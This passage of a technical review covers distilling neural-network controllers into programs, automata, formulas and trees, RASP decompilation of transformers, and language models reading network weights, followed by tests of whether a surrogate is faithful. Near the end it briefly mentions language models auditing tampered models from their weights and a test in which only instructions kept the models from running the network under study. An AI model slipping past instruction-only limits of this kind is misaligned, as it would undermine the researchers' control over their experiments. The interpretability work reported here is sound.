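| Program without branches | 61.6 | 165.1 |
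| Search without a teacher | 127.1 | – |
| Search without the extra states | – | – |
| Search without the template | – | – |

The program was 13% slower than its teacher on the easy track and 45% slower on Aalborg. On Aalborg the search failed without the teacher, without the extra states and without the template. The branches hardly mattered, so most of the driving skill must be in the PID controllers.

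The program is less convincing as a description of the teacher. During a race on the easy track, the standard deviation of the steering actions was 0.60 for the teacher and 0.13 for the program. On Aalborg, it was 0.90 for the teacher and 0.25 for the program. Gentler steering may be an advantage in a car, but someone who read the program to learn how the teacher drives would wrongly conclude that it steers gently.

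The program also completed four tracks that the search had not used, while the network crashed on all four. Verma and colleagues suggest that a well-designed template keeps a program from fitting one track too closely. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the program did better because it drove more slowly, which makes unfamiliar corners easier. They trained new networks with a reward that gave half as much credit for speed. Of 30 networks trained on the easy track, 13 learned to complete it, and of those 13, about 10 also completed one unseen track and about 9 the other. Of 15 trained on Aalborg, only 4 learned to complete it, but all 4 also completed both unseen tracks they were tested on. A network that drives cautiously can therefore handle new tracks as well as a program, although most of these networks never learned to complete a lap.

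### Changing the teacher along with the program

A fixed teacher causes two problems. It may do things that no program in the template can express, and if it drives badly, so will the program. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, address both with a method called PROPEL, which produces a new teacher in every round. It starts from a program and adds a small neural correction to its output:

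action = program(s) + λ × network(s)

Reinforcement learning trains the network while the program stays fixed, and a small λ keeps the combined controller close to the program. A search like the one above then finds a new program that imitates the combined controller, and the next round starts from that program. Since each teacher is only a small improvement on an existing program, another program is more likely to be able to imitate it.

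The experiments covered five TORCS tracks, with 25 training runs on each. Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL with programs and with regression trees, which have a number at each leaf. They compared these with a program from the 2018 method and a tree from VIPER, both of which imitate a fixed network. The table gives the median lap time in seconds for three of the tracks, followed by the share of runs that ended in a crash.

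| | G-Track | Aalborg | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 78.8 (24%) | 101.1 (40%) | crashed (92%) |
| Program, 2018 method | 108.3 (24%) | 163.3 (40%) | crashed (92%) |
| Program, PROPEL | 93.7 (4%) | 147.3 (12%) | 256.6 (16%) |
| Tree, VIPER | 83.6 (24%) | 110.6 (40%) | crashed (92%) |
| Tree, PROPEL | 78.3 (4%) | 109.8 (16%) | 236.0 (36%) |

The controllers that imitated a fixed network crashed exactly as often as the network did. PROPEL crashed much less often, partly because it started from a hand-written PID controller that never crashed and took 313 seconds to get around G-Track. When PROPEL started from trained networks instead, it too failed on several tracks.

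The trees were faster than the programs on every track where both finished, so a controller that jumps between fixed actions can be good enough for driving. The programs transferred better to new tracks. The five tracks give 20 pairs of a training track and a different test track. PROPEL's programs completed a lap in at least half of the runs on 10 of these pairs, and the network did so on 2. The trees fell between the two.

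PROPEL is of little use for explaining an existing network, because its teacher changes in every round to suit the program. The final program is a replacement for the original network, and comparing the two shows only how two different controllers drive.

### Automata for networks with memory

The racing programs use at most the last five readings of a sensor. A recurrent network can retain information for much longer, because it updates a vector of numbers after each input, and this vector can carry information from any earlier input. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, convert recurrent networks that accept or reject strings of letters into automata. To use the method on a controller, an engineer would have to map the observations to a finite set of letters and adapt the method to output actions instead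 of yes or no.

The method is based on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string, and running the network gives the answer. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same strings as the network. If it doesn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a string on which they differ.

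As an invented example, suppose a network has learned to accept strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. Membership queries show that it accepts the empty string and 0 but rejects 1, so the automaton needs at least two states. The network also rejects 10 and accepts 11, so a 0 seems to change nothing and a 1 seems to switch between the two states. L* proposes this automaton. If the network wrongly accepts 0000001, an equivalence query may return that string. L* then adds states until the automaton makes the same mistake, because the automaton is meant to describe what the network learned, including its errors.

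Equivalence queries are hard to answer because there are infinitely many strings, and the network's vector can take so many values that a complete check is probably intractable. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rougher automaton by dividing the space of possible vectors into regions and treating each region as a state. They explore it alongside the proposed automaton, and when the two classify a string differently, they run the network on that string. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the rougher one is wrong, they split one of its regions and restart the comparison.

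The check ends when the two automata agree, but agreement doesn't prove that either matches the network, because both can be wrong about the same string. The check can wrongly accept an automaton but can't wrongly reject one, because every counterexample is checked against the network. In one of 54 tests on randomly generated languages, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. In 36 of the tests, the method recovered exactly the language that the network had been trained on.

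The method ran for at most 30 seconds on each of nine networks trained on languages that need ten states. Eight of the automata had 10 or 11 states, and one had 155. On average, the automata agreed with the networks at least 99.8% of the time, even on strings of 1,000 letters. An older method, which divides the range of every number in the vector into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states on the same networks and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

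The method also finds faults that ordinary tests miss. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search soon found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the search did not produce a readable automaton. After about three minutes it produced one with 134 states that classified strings little better than chance, and then it ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. Another network was trained to check that brackets match, which no finite automaton can do for unlimited nesting. Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the extracted automaton, which reached a depth of eight in 400 seconds. When random strings replaced the region-based check, the automaton reached a depth of only two or three.

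### A transformer that writes formulas

All these searches start from scratch for each new controller. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, instead trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to write a formula directly from a controller's inputs and actions. Their controllers steer simulated creatures that live on a grid and eat grass. Each controller is a network with 300 weights and 11 inputs, which describe the nearby grass, other creatures, and the creature's own energy and age. The network chooses whether the creature moves in one of four directions or stays put.

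Wang and colleagues trained the transformer on 450,100 random formulas and no data from creatures. They calculated each formula's actions on random inputs, then trained the transformer to recover the formula from 64 pairs of inputs and actions. This works because random formulas are easy to generate in bulk, whereas nobody has a correct formula for an evolved network to use as a training example.

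For the test, Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 simulations and selected 243 of the 5.6 million creatures that had lived. These had survived for a long time, usually chose the action that gained the most energy and did not repeat one action too often. Each creature's network then produced actions for 1,024 random inputs. They used half of these input-action pairs to find a formula and half to test it. They compared the transformer with decision trees of 5, 10 and 20 splits and with a genetic algorithm, which evolved 384 formulas at a time, much as in the steps above.

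The transformer took 0.63 seconds per creature in its fastest setting and 4.08 seconds in a more thorough one. In both settings, its formulas were more accurate on average on the test inputs than the genetic algorithm's, even when the genetic algorithm had 45 minutes per creature. Training the transformer took about 28 hours, enough time for the genetic algorithm to process 37 creatures at 45 minutes each. Wang and colleagues' main objection to the trees is that they are hard to read, because a reader must trace even a tree with five splits path by path.

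For one creature in a preliminary experiment, the transformer gave this formula:

```
argmax(grass left, grass up, grass right, age)
```

The four positions stand for left, up, right and down. The creature goes left, up or right, whichever has the most grass, unless its age, on a scale from 0 to 1, is higher than all three grass values. Then it goes down. The formula matched the network on 509 of 512 random inputs (99.4%).

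That figure may not hold for the states a creature meets in its life. In the random inputs, every age and every amount of grass is equally likely and the two are unrelated, whereas a real creature ages steadily and eats the grass around it. If the formula is right, the creature should go down more often as it ages, but the test doesn't measure how well the formula and the controller agree in the states it really meets. The comparison also favours formulas over trees, because the creatures were selected for moving towards food and the formula language has an operator that picks the largest of several values, which a tree can only approximate.

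The transformer also works only for this one task. It requires the same 11 inputs and can produce formulas only in the language that Wang and colleagues designed for these creatures, with at most 30 symbols per formula. Translating a controller with different sensors would require a new language, new training formulas and a new transformer. The current transformer has 5.4 million weights, about 18,000 times as many as the networks it translates.

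## Translating the weights themselves into code

Fitting a tree or a formula requires only the network's outputs, so the result depends on which states someone queried. The weights hold more information. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and architecture together specify its behaviour on every possible input. Anyone who can turn them into code can therefore work out what a controller would do in a state it has never encountered.

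### A two-unit network by hand

Exact conversion is easiest for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU is off and outputs zero when the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. Otherwise, it is on and outputs that sum. The network therefore computes a single linear formula for all inputs that switch on the same units. The whole network can be written as a decision tree, with tests that determine which formula applies.

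In an invented example, p and v are again a car's distance to the right of the centre line and its drift to the right. A network with two hidden units steers the car:

```
h1 = max(0, p + v)
h2 = max(0, v - 0.5)
score = h1 - 2*h2 - 0.2
steer left if score > 0, otherwise steer right
```

Each unit can be on or off, so there are four cases:

| h1 | h2 | Applies when | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
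| off | off | p + v ≤ 0 and v ≤ 0.5 | −0.2 | right |
| on | off | p + v > 0 and v ≤ 0.5 | p + v − 0.2 | left if p + v > 0.2 |
| off | on | p + v ≤ 0 and v > 0.5 | 0.8 − 2v | right, as the score is below −0.2 |
| on | on | p + v > 0 and v > 0.5 | p − v + 0.8 | left if p − v > −0.8 |

A little more algebra merges all four cases into one rule:

```
steer left if p + v > 0.2 and p - v > -0.8
otherwise steer right
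```

This rule and the network choose the same action for every p and v. The condition on p + v makes sense because it steers the car back when the car is too far right or drifting right. The condition on p − v is a fault. If the car is on the centre line and drifting right at 0.9, then p − v is −0.9 and the network steers right, further off the road. A tree fitted to runs in which v never rises above 0.5 would not contain this condition, because it never changes the action at those speeds, so the tree could match the network on every recorded state without revealing the fault.

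Chang and colleagues automate this kind of conversion in *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees*. Their method leaves out branches that no input can reach. If the engineer states that v never exceeds 0.5, the method doesn't split on h2, because that unit is off throughout the domain. It also stops splitting once p + v is known to be negative, because the score is then always −0.2, which determines the action. Only one test remains, p + v > 0.2. This tree is exact on the stated domain but wrong outside it, so the translation depends on the choice of domain.

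### How the number of patterns grows

With n units there can be up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, but a controller with few inputs produces far fewer. In the example, each unit switches between on and off at a straight line in the plane of p and v. A new line can cross each earlier line only once, so the nth line adds at most n regions. The total is at most 1 + n(n + 1)/2, which gives 4 regions for two units and 529 for 32. A second layer of 32 units can divide each of those regions into up to 529 pieces, for a total of at most 279,841.

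This geometric limit disappears when a network has many inputs. With at least 32 inputs, a first layer of 32 units can produce all 2³² patterns (about 4.3 billion), and a second layer of the same size raises the ceiling to 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹). These are upper limits, and a narrow domain can rule out most of the patterns, but exact trees are still practical mainly for small networks with few inputs, such as those for MountainCar, which has two. Even a small exact tree can be hard to read because each test uses a weighted sum of the inputs, as in an oblique tree.

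### Rewriting a transformer as a program

One way to make a larger network readable is to rewrite it exactly and then remove whatever doesn't affect its output. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does this with small transformers. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols and keeps a vector of numbers for each position. In every layer, several attention heads collect information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The last layer gives every possible output symbol a score. These transformers complete strings rather than control anything, but like a controller, they choose from a fixed set of options at each step.

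The target language is D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, which Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. A program starts with two variables, `token`, which records the symbol at each position, and `pos`, which records the position itself. It has four main operations:

| Operation | What it does | Corresponding part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | scores pairs of positions by comparing their variables | a head's choice of where to look |
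| `aggregate` | turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, then averages a variable over the current and earlier positions | the information a head collects |
| `element_wise_op` | applies a function at each position separately | the feed-forward network |
| `project` | turns a variable into a score for each output symbol | the output layer |

The rewriting replaces vectors of unnamed entries with variables whose entries are named. At the start, a position's vector is the sum of two parts, E × token and P × pos, where E and P are learned matrices. A head compares two positions by multiplying one vector by a learned matrix Q and the other by a learned matrix K, then taking the dot product of the results. Since each vector has two parts, the score is the sum of four terms, one for each pairing of `token` and `pos`. The term that compares symbols with symbols uses the matrix EᵀQᵀKE, which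 has one row and one column per symbol, however large the transformer's vectors are. Each entry of this matrix gives this term of the score that a position holding, say, a "b" assigns to an earlier position holding an "a", whereas single entries of E, Q or K have no meaning on their own.

Layer normalisation prevents this separation because it divides a vector by the spread of its entries, so the divisor changes with every input and the matrices are no longer fixed. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a constant. They prove that if this leaves the transformer's output unchanged, some D-RASP program matches that output on every input, and they show how to calculate the program from the weights. In practice the replacement is approximate. They tune the constants to keep the predictions as close as possible to the original model's, but this doesn't work for some models.

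The exact program is also far too long to read, because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. Take a four-layer transformer with four heads per layer, where each feed-forward network is split into one function per variable, as Huang and colleagues do to make the functions easier to understand. Each layer keeps the variables it receives and adds four averages of each, which multiplies the number of variables by five. The functions then double that number. The 2 starting variables become 20, then 200, then 2,000 after three layers. In the fourth layer, each head compares every variable with every variable, which takes 4 million `select` lines per head, or 16 million for all four. The full program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer model with four heads.

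### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues shorten the program in three steps:

1. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible without changing the predictions much. A closed connection supplies a constant or nothing at all, and variables that no later line uses disappear.
2. They try to replace each remaining function with one from a library. For example, one library function puts a 1 at the largest entry of a variable and 0 everywhere else.
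3. They do the same for the matrices. The entry `k==q` in the library selects positions where two variables match, and `k==q-1` selects the position just before the current one. If no library matrix works, they look for one with few non-zero entries, all of them whole numbers.

Pruning with gates is causal because a connection survives only if closing its gate would change the output. Deleting weights just because they are small could remove something important. For the deeper models, the full program would have millions of lines and be impractical to prune directly, so the method expands and prunes it in stages.

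A translation succeeds if the program matches the model on at least 90% of test inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program makes the same prediction as the model at every position where the model received feedback during training. If a string has 50 such positions and the mistakes are independent, the program needs to agree with the model on about 99.8% of individual predictions. A successful program can still differ from the model on up to one string in ten. The original rewriting is exact when the assumption about layer normalisation holds, but the short program that people read is an approximation, and its accuracy can only be established by testing.

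One of the extracted programs handles brackets. The model reads a string of opening and closing brackets, nested at most four deep, and at each position it has to indicate which symbols could come next. The whole program has four lines. With simpler names and notation, they are:

```
1. shares  = aggregate(token)
2. verdict = element_wise_op(shares)
3. scores  = project(verdict)
4. allowed = sigmoid(scores)
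```

Line 1 has no selectors, so it takes a plain average to get the share of each symbol so far. Line 2 makes the decision. Line 3 passes the result on unchanged. Line 4 converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the symbol may come next.

Each string begins with a start marker. After `(()`, a quarter of the symbols are start markers, half are opening brackets and a quarter are closing brackets. Huang and colleagues read line 2 as allowing another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the start marker's share. This allows another opening bracket after `(()`, where the difference is ¼ and the limit is 1, but not after `((((`, where both are ⅘. A closing bracket may follow if there are more opening than closing brackets, and the string may end if there are equally many. Averaging turns the counts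 into shares, but because the start marker occurs exactly once, dividing by its share recovers them.

Line 2 is still a small neural function because no library function could replace it. Huang and colleagues illustrate its behavior by showing its outputs for eleven sample inputs. The extracted code shows which information reaches the decision, but the rule in words comes from examining examples. On the same task with depth limits of 2 and 12, the models weighted the two kinds of bracket differently and the programs were more complicated. With a depth limit of 3, the model didn't work with the constant divisor.

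The program for copying a string without repeated symbols consists entirely of library operations. At each position, it records the previous symbol. It then finds the position where the recorded symbol matches the one it has just written, and outputs the symbol at that position. For example, when copying `7 3 9`, after writing 7 it finds the position that follows the 7 and writes 3.

### Which transformers have a short program

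Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. The algorithmic tasks included copying, sorting and counting. In the formal-language tasks, such as the one with brackets, fixed rules determine which symbols may come next. The table gives the number of tasks for which decompilation succeeded.

| | Model also works on longer inputs | Model fails on longer inputs |
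|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Successful programs were often much shorter than the exact ones. The 56-line and 16-million-line programs for finding the most frequent character in a string both shrank to three lines, so a larger network doesn't necessarily need a longer program.

Earlier theoretical work had suggested that a transformer generalises to longer inputs if a short RASP program can solve the task. Huang and colleagues therefore expected decompilation to fail on the models that didn't generalise, which may rely on a mix of tricks that no short program can express. They regard these failures as a finding about transformers, not a weakness of the method. The evidence fits that view, but a failed attempt can't establish that no short program exists. Decompilation also failed for five languages on which the model did generalise,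 and they accept that it can miss a short program if the constant divisor changes the output or the feed-forward functions can't be split.

If the pattern also held for controllers, the networks most likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions would be the ones with no short program to find. That would be inconvenient, because engineers often want to read a controller precisely because it might fail in such conditions. The experiments so far don't show whether the pattern extends to controllers, since they used small transformers, each trained on one synthetic task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, though parts of one might be.

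### From Breakout weights to Python

The RASP decompiler follows a fixed procedure. Another approach is to have a model interpret the weights. In 2024, Atkinson described work on training special networks to do this, but much of it had aimed to recover training settings or predict test performance rather than recover a program. General-purpose language models have since gone further.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, on 2 November 2026. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights what it had learned to do, repair a small language model and write the weights of new networks from scratch. One of the new networks played a miniature version of Breakout, a video game in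 which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Astra wrote all 20,486 of its weights in a single reply, without running any code, and the network scored 517.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues began checking these claims the next day at the Alan Turing Institute in London (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). They had Astra write three new Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. They then had two language models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, do the reverse, each turning an Astra-written network back into Python.

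Each model worked separately. It received the weights, the architecture, the rules and source code of the game, and a description of the inputs and outputs. It could use Python to analyse the weights, but it was instructed not to run the network or any of its layers, and not to simulate the game. It therefore had to work out the controller's behaviour without seeing any of its decisions. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four.

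Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested, and both averaged 502.9 points across 1,000 games, the same as the network. The two models' explanations of the network also matched. Two units detect which way the ball is moving, four calculate the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls, and the next layer moves the paddle towards that column. Nothing connects the bricks to the decision, so they can't affect any move. A surrogate fitted to the recorded moves could also leave out the bricks, but that wouldn't establish that they never affect the network's moves.

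Further tests suggest that the models derived their programs from the weights and not from their knowledge of Breakout. Even without any information about the game, both wrote programs that matched the network's outputs for every board situation, and both inferred that the inputs form a 10 × 10 grid. They also decompiled much weaker Breakout networks by other language models, with scores of 336, 14 and 1, and again matched every tested state, including the networks' mistakes. A set of rules can match the network that scored 336, by Opus 5.5, exactly only on boards that can occur in a real game, because its decision units don't always switch fully on or off.

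### Why that network was easy to read

Astra's network isn't typical of trained controllers, because no training produced it. A language model had decided on a strategy and what each unit should compute, then set the weights accordingly. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are non-zero, and only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. In a ReLU network, six units have at most 64 on/off patterns, against 4.3 billion for 32. Goworek and colleagues compared the written networks with one trained by Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

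| | Written by Astra | Written by Opus 5.5 | Trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights set | 4% | 6% | nearly all |
| Median size of a weight | 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | 108 | below 9 |

Large weights make a unit behave like a switch, which is easy to translate into an `if` statement. The two models' explanation also matched the design Astra had described when it wrote the network. The decompilers had recovered a program that existed before the weights, much as a software decompiler recovers source code from a compiled file. Goworek and colleagues report no comparable match for a trained network.

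Other results support this account. Language models could write a good strategy for Breakout or Asterix in Python about a generation before they could write one as weights. Claude Opus 5's Python program for Breakout scored 580, while its networks scored about 31. Astra's networks score half to two-thirds as much as its programs. Andreas Maier, whose critique Goworek and colleagues cite, also describes writing a network in this way as compiling a hand-designed program.

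Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a short set of rules. Its three networks classified 49.6% of test images correctly on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and training the same architecture gives 96.7%. This experiment doesn't test reading directly, but it shows how much can depend on having a program. Most tasks that people train networks for are more like digit recognition than Breakout in this respect.

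### Reading networks that learned their weights

The MIT group had also shown Astra the weights of four trained game-playing networks, for Breakout, Pong, Freeway and Pac-Man. When Goworek and colleagues repeated the test, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. With the weights in each matrix shuffled, both did no better than chance.

The control with shuffled weights is essential because a language model can be confidently wrong. Given the shuffled game networks, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight, with a median confidence of 80%. A single success can also mislead. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found that the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, running on his laptop, could interpret weights. But Goworek and colleagues found that it named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 with shuffled weights.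 The model extracts some information from the weights, but it was wrong in most attempts.

Identifying the game a network plays is a much smaller achievement than translating its controller, and a person can do much of it without a language model. The networks receive the board as a 10 × 10 grid, with separate inputs for the player's piece, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, so each weight in the first layer corresponds to a known square and type of object. Sean Goedecke, another critic cited by Goworek and colleagues, used a few lines of code to add up the size of the weights for each square and plot the totals as a heatmap. The heatmaps show Breakout's paddle as a row at the bottom, and also show Pac-Man's maze.

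These heatmaps mostly show where each type of object appeared during training, and little about what the controller did in response. If a type of object never appears on a square, the corresponding input is always zero, so training never changes its weights and they keep their small initial values.

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra read more than the layout by training networks on three new games and showing it each network three times. In one, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its bullets. In another, a version of Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. In the third, the player can't leave the middle row, "up" and "down" fire shots at targets, and missed shots reappear on the other side of the screen.

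| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | a moving goal on the bottom row, moving hazards, and that "up" has no effect | that the spaceship fires the hazards |
| Whac-A-Mole | nine holes in a square, some of them dangerous, and the name of the game | how to hit a mole: it thought that stepping on one was enough |
| Shooter | a player confined to one row and, in one run of three, that "up" and "down" shoot | that missed shots come back; two runs took the targets for things to catch |

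The layouts Astra described came from the networks. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for only ten million steps, used six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But Astra fell back on familiar games when the mechanics didn't fit, and called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs. It described the Whac-A-Mole board correctly but concluded that the player avoids the action that hits the moles, which is the most important action in the game.

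The one success with mechanics came from reasoning about the weights. In the shooter game, Astra inferred that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, because both had strong, specialised weights even though the player never left its row. It gave this inference 64% confidence. The inference is a useful hypothesis for an engineer to test by running the network, but it falls far short of a program that reproduces the network's moves.

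### Objections and limits

Goworek and colleagues report that Matthew Honnibal objects to the MIT group's claim that language models can "natively" read weights. Only three of the group's experiments used raw weights alone. In every experiment on a language model, Astra could also use Python, and in the best-known one it could run the model it was examining.

In that experiment, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that kept repeating itself. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Astra traced the repetition to two layers and changed 131,072 of about 800 million weights, or 0.016%. Qwen's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of its answers that ran on to the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. The edit let Qwen finish more of its answers but didn't teach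 it any mathematics. The same approach brought no significant improvement on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely repeated itself, because its errors in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause. Curtis Pyke found that Qwen's gain also shrinks sharply when the settings for sampling its words are changed.

The comparison with trained Breakout networks is also weak evidence of how good a written network is, because the baseline was probably poorly trained. The MIT group's PPO network scored 25 after 500 million steps, and the network that Astra wrote scored 517, but Goworek and colleagues cite a well-tuned version of PPO that reached about 679 on a similar setup.

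Fazl Barez of Oxford University told Hindustan Times that Astra's ability probably emerged because its training included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. One of the MIT group's examples fits this explanation. Astra multiplied weight matrices together to find the attention heads that copy earlier text in a small language model. Human researchers had already published this method, which is closely related to the step Huang and colleagues use to get their symbol-by-symbol matrices. If Barez is right, language models may be good at applying known methods quickly but less reliable on networks for which no method exists.

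Goworek and colleagues' own evidence comes from three days of work. Most results rest on one to five runs per model and task, all the networks were small, and digits were the only task without an obvious program. When auditing language models from their weights, Astra often identified the tampered model but never described what the tampering did. In the decompilation test, only instructions kept the two models from running the network, although another AI agent later checked and found no breach. Astra and Opus 5.5 also wrote most of the study's code, including code for experiments on themselves, and nobody has reviewed it independently.

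## Checking that the readable form matches the network

The Python programs that language models derived from a Breakout network matched it in all 49,189 states that Goworek and colleagues tested. The power grid tree matched its teacher in only 78.3% of states, yet kept the grid running for longer. Neither result is enough to show how far a reader can rely on the program or the tree to describe the network. An engineer can run six checks, roughly in order of difficulty:

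| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on states the teacher visits | The readable form describes the teacher's usual decisions | What happens after the readable form's first deviation |
| Agreement on states the readable form visits | The two also agree where the readable form takes the system | States that neither has visited |
| Return | The readable form does the task about as well | Whether it does the task in the same way |
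| Agreement under changed conditions | The match extends beyond the original setting | Changes that nobody tested |
| Worst case | A search found no serious failure, or a proof rules one out | Failures the search missed, or cases outside the proof's assumptions |
| Agreement of the internal computation | The two reach their decisions in a similar way | Parts of the network that nobody compared |

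An engineer who wants to replace the network needs the results on return, changed conditions and the worst case. Someone who wants to explain the network also needs the three results on agreement. An exact translation needs testing only to catch mistakes in the conversion software.

### Agreement on the teacher's states

To check the match, the engineer runs the teacher again and counts how often the surrogate picks the same action. The test needs entirely new runs. If the engineer tests on random states held out from the runs used for fitting, nearly every one will have a close copy in the training data, one step earlier or later, and the surrogate will seem to match the teacher better than it does.

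A surrogate can match its teacher in a high percentage of steps and still disagree with it at least once in almost every run. If the two agree in 98% of states and the steps are independent, a run of 500 steps contains 500 × 0.02 = 10 disagreements on average. The chance of a run with none is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 24,000. For 95% of runs to have no disagreement, the surrogate would have to match the teacher in about 99.99% of states. Real disagreements often cluster, for example where two actions are almost equally good, so more runs are free of them than this calculation suggests. Counting the matching runs directly is safer, much as Huang and colleagues did when they required a match on 90% of whole inputs.

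As with the power grid tree, the agreement percentage also needs to be compared with a baseline. *ReShap* (2026) reports the agreement of several surrogates on Atari games, but omits one surrogate on two games because the teacher's recorded runs contained only one distinct action. A surrogate that always took that action would score 100% without describing any decision. If a teacher takes its most common action 94% of the time, a surrogate with 95% agreement disagrees with the teacher only a sixth less often than one that always takes that action.

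Even a perfect score has a margin of error. If the true mismatch rate is p, the chance of seeing no mismatch in n independent states is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 49,189, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.006%. (Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer.) If the states were independent, the Breakout result would bound the mismatch rate at about 0.006% with 95% confidence. At that rate, about 3% of 500-step runs would contain a mismatch. The bound applies only to states drawn in the same way as the sample, so it doesn't cover boards that those games rarely or never produced.

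States from the same game are not independent. The ball moves only a little between consecutive states, so a program that handles one state correctly will usually handle the next one too. The ball can also repeat a path it has already taken. If the 49,189 states had come from 100 games, a cautious engineer would count each game as one observation. Finding no mismatches would then show, with the same confidence, only that at most about 3% of games contain one. Goworek and colleagues have a stronger case than this because the programs came from the weights, not from a sample of moves.

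Agreement on the teacher's states also limits how much return a surrogate can lose. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) proves this bound for a teacher that always takes its first choice:

```
lost return <= 2 * R_max * ε / (1 - γ)^2
```

Here ε is the disagreement rate, R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and γ is the discount factor. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100. At a disagreement rate of 1%, the bound is 200, the full width of that range, so it is useful only at lower rates. At 0.1%, the bound is 20. The paper deals with tasks that have finitely many states, where a computer can calculate ε exactly instead of estimating it from runs. The bound doesn't cover a teacher that picks its actions partly at random.

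### Agreement on the surrogate's states

Here the surrogate controls the task, and the engineer looks up the teacher's action in each state, as DAgger does during fitting.

Comparing a surrogate with its teacher on recorded states can miss problems that appear when the surrogate is in control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an example in which the teacher is a network that balances a pole on a cart with smoothly varying forces, and the surrogate is a tree with one fixed force per leaf. On identical recorded states, the tree's forces rose and fell with the teacher's. When the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other, which could damage a real motor.

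High agreement on the states a surrogate visits can be misleading too. Suppose the surrogate gets stuck in a loop of 50 states, and the teacher would act differently in one of them. They agree on 98% of the states, but the teacher's action in the remaining one might have got the system out of the loop.

### Return

Two controllers that take the same action in every state earn the same return on average, but controllers that act differently can also earn equal returns. For example, if a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right in the same time, a surrogate that goes left can earn the same return as a teacher that goes right. A higher return is even evidence against faithfulness, because a surrogate that reliably outperforms its teacher must be making some different decisions.

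Higher agreement can also come with lower return, as in Bastani and colleagues' corridor. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives two measured examples from Atari games. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with its teacher in only 54.7% of states but outperformed it. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression, which is a simple statistical model, agreed with its teacher in 82.9% of states but played badly.

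Liu and colleagues make a closer comparison in a StarCraft II battle where the controller commands eight marines. They tried their own fitting method on trees, on nearest-neighbour models, which copy the teacher's actions in the most similar recorded states, and on support vector machines, which learn boundaries between the actions.

| Surrogate | Agreement with teacher | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
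| Tree, VIPER | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree, DAgger | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Support vector machine, Liu and colleagues' method | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| Nearest neighbour, Liu and colleagues' method | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Tree, Liu and colleagues' method | 79.1% | 24.0% |

Agreement with the network varied by less than three points across the surrogates, but the share of battles won ranged from almost none to almost 80%. The surrogate with the highest agreement won less than a third as often as the support vector machine, probably because a few decisions settle most battles.

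### Agreement under changed conditions

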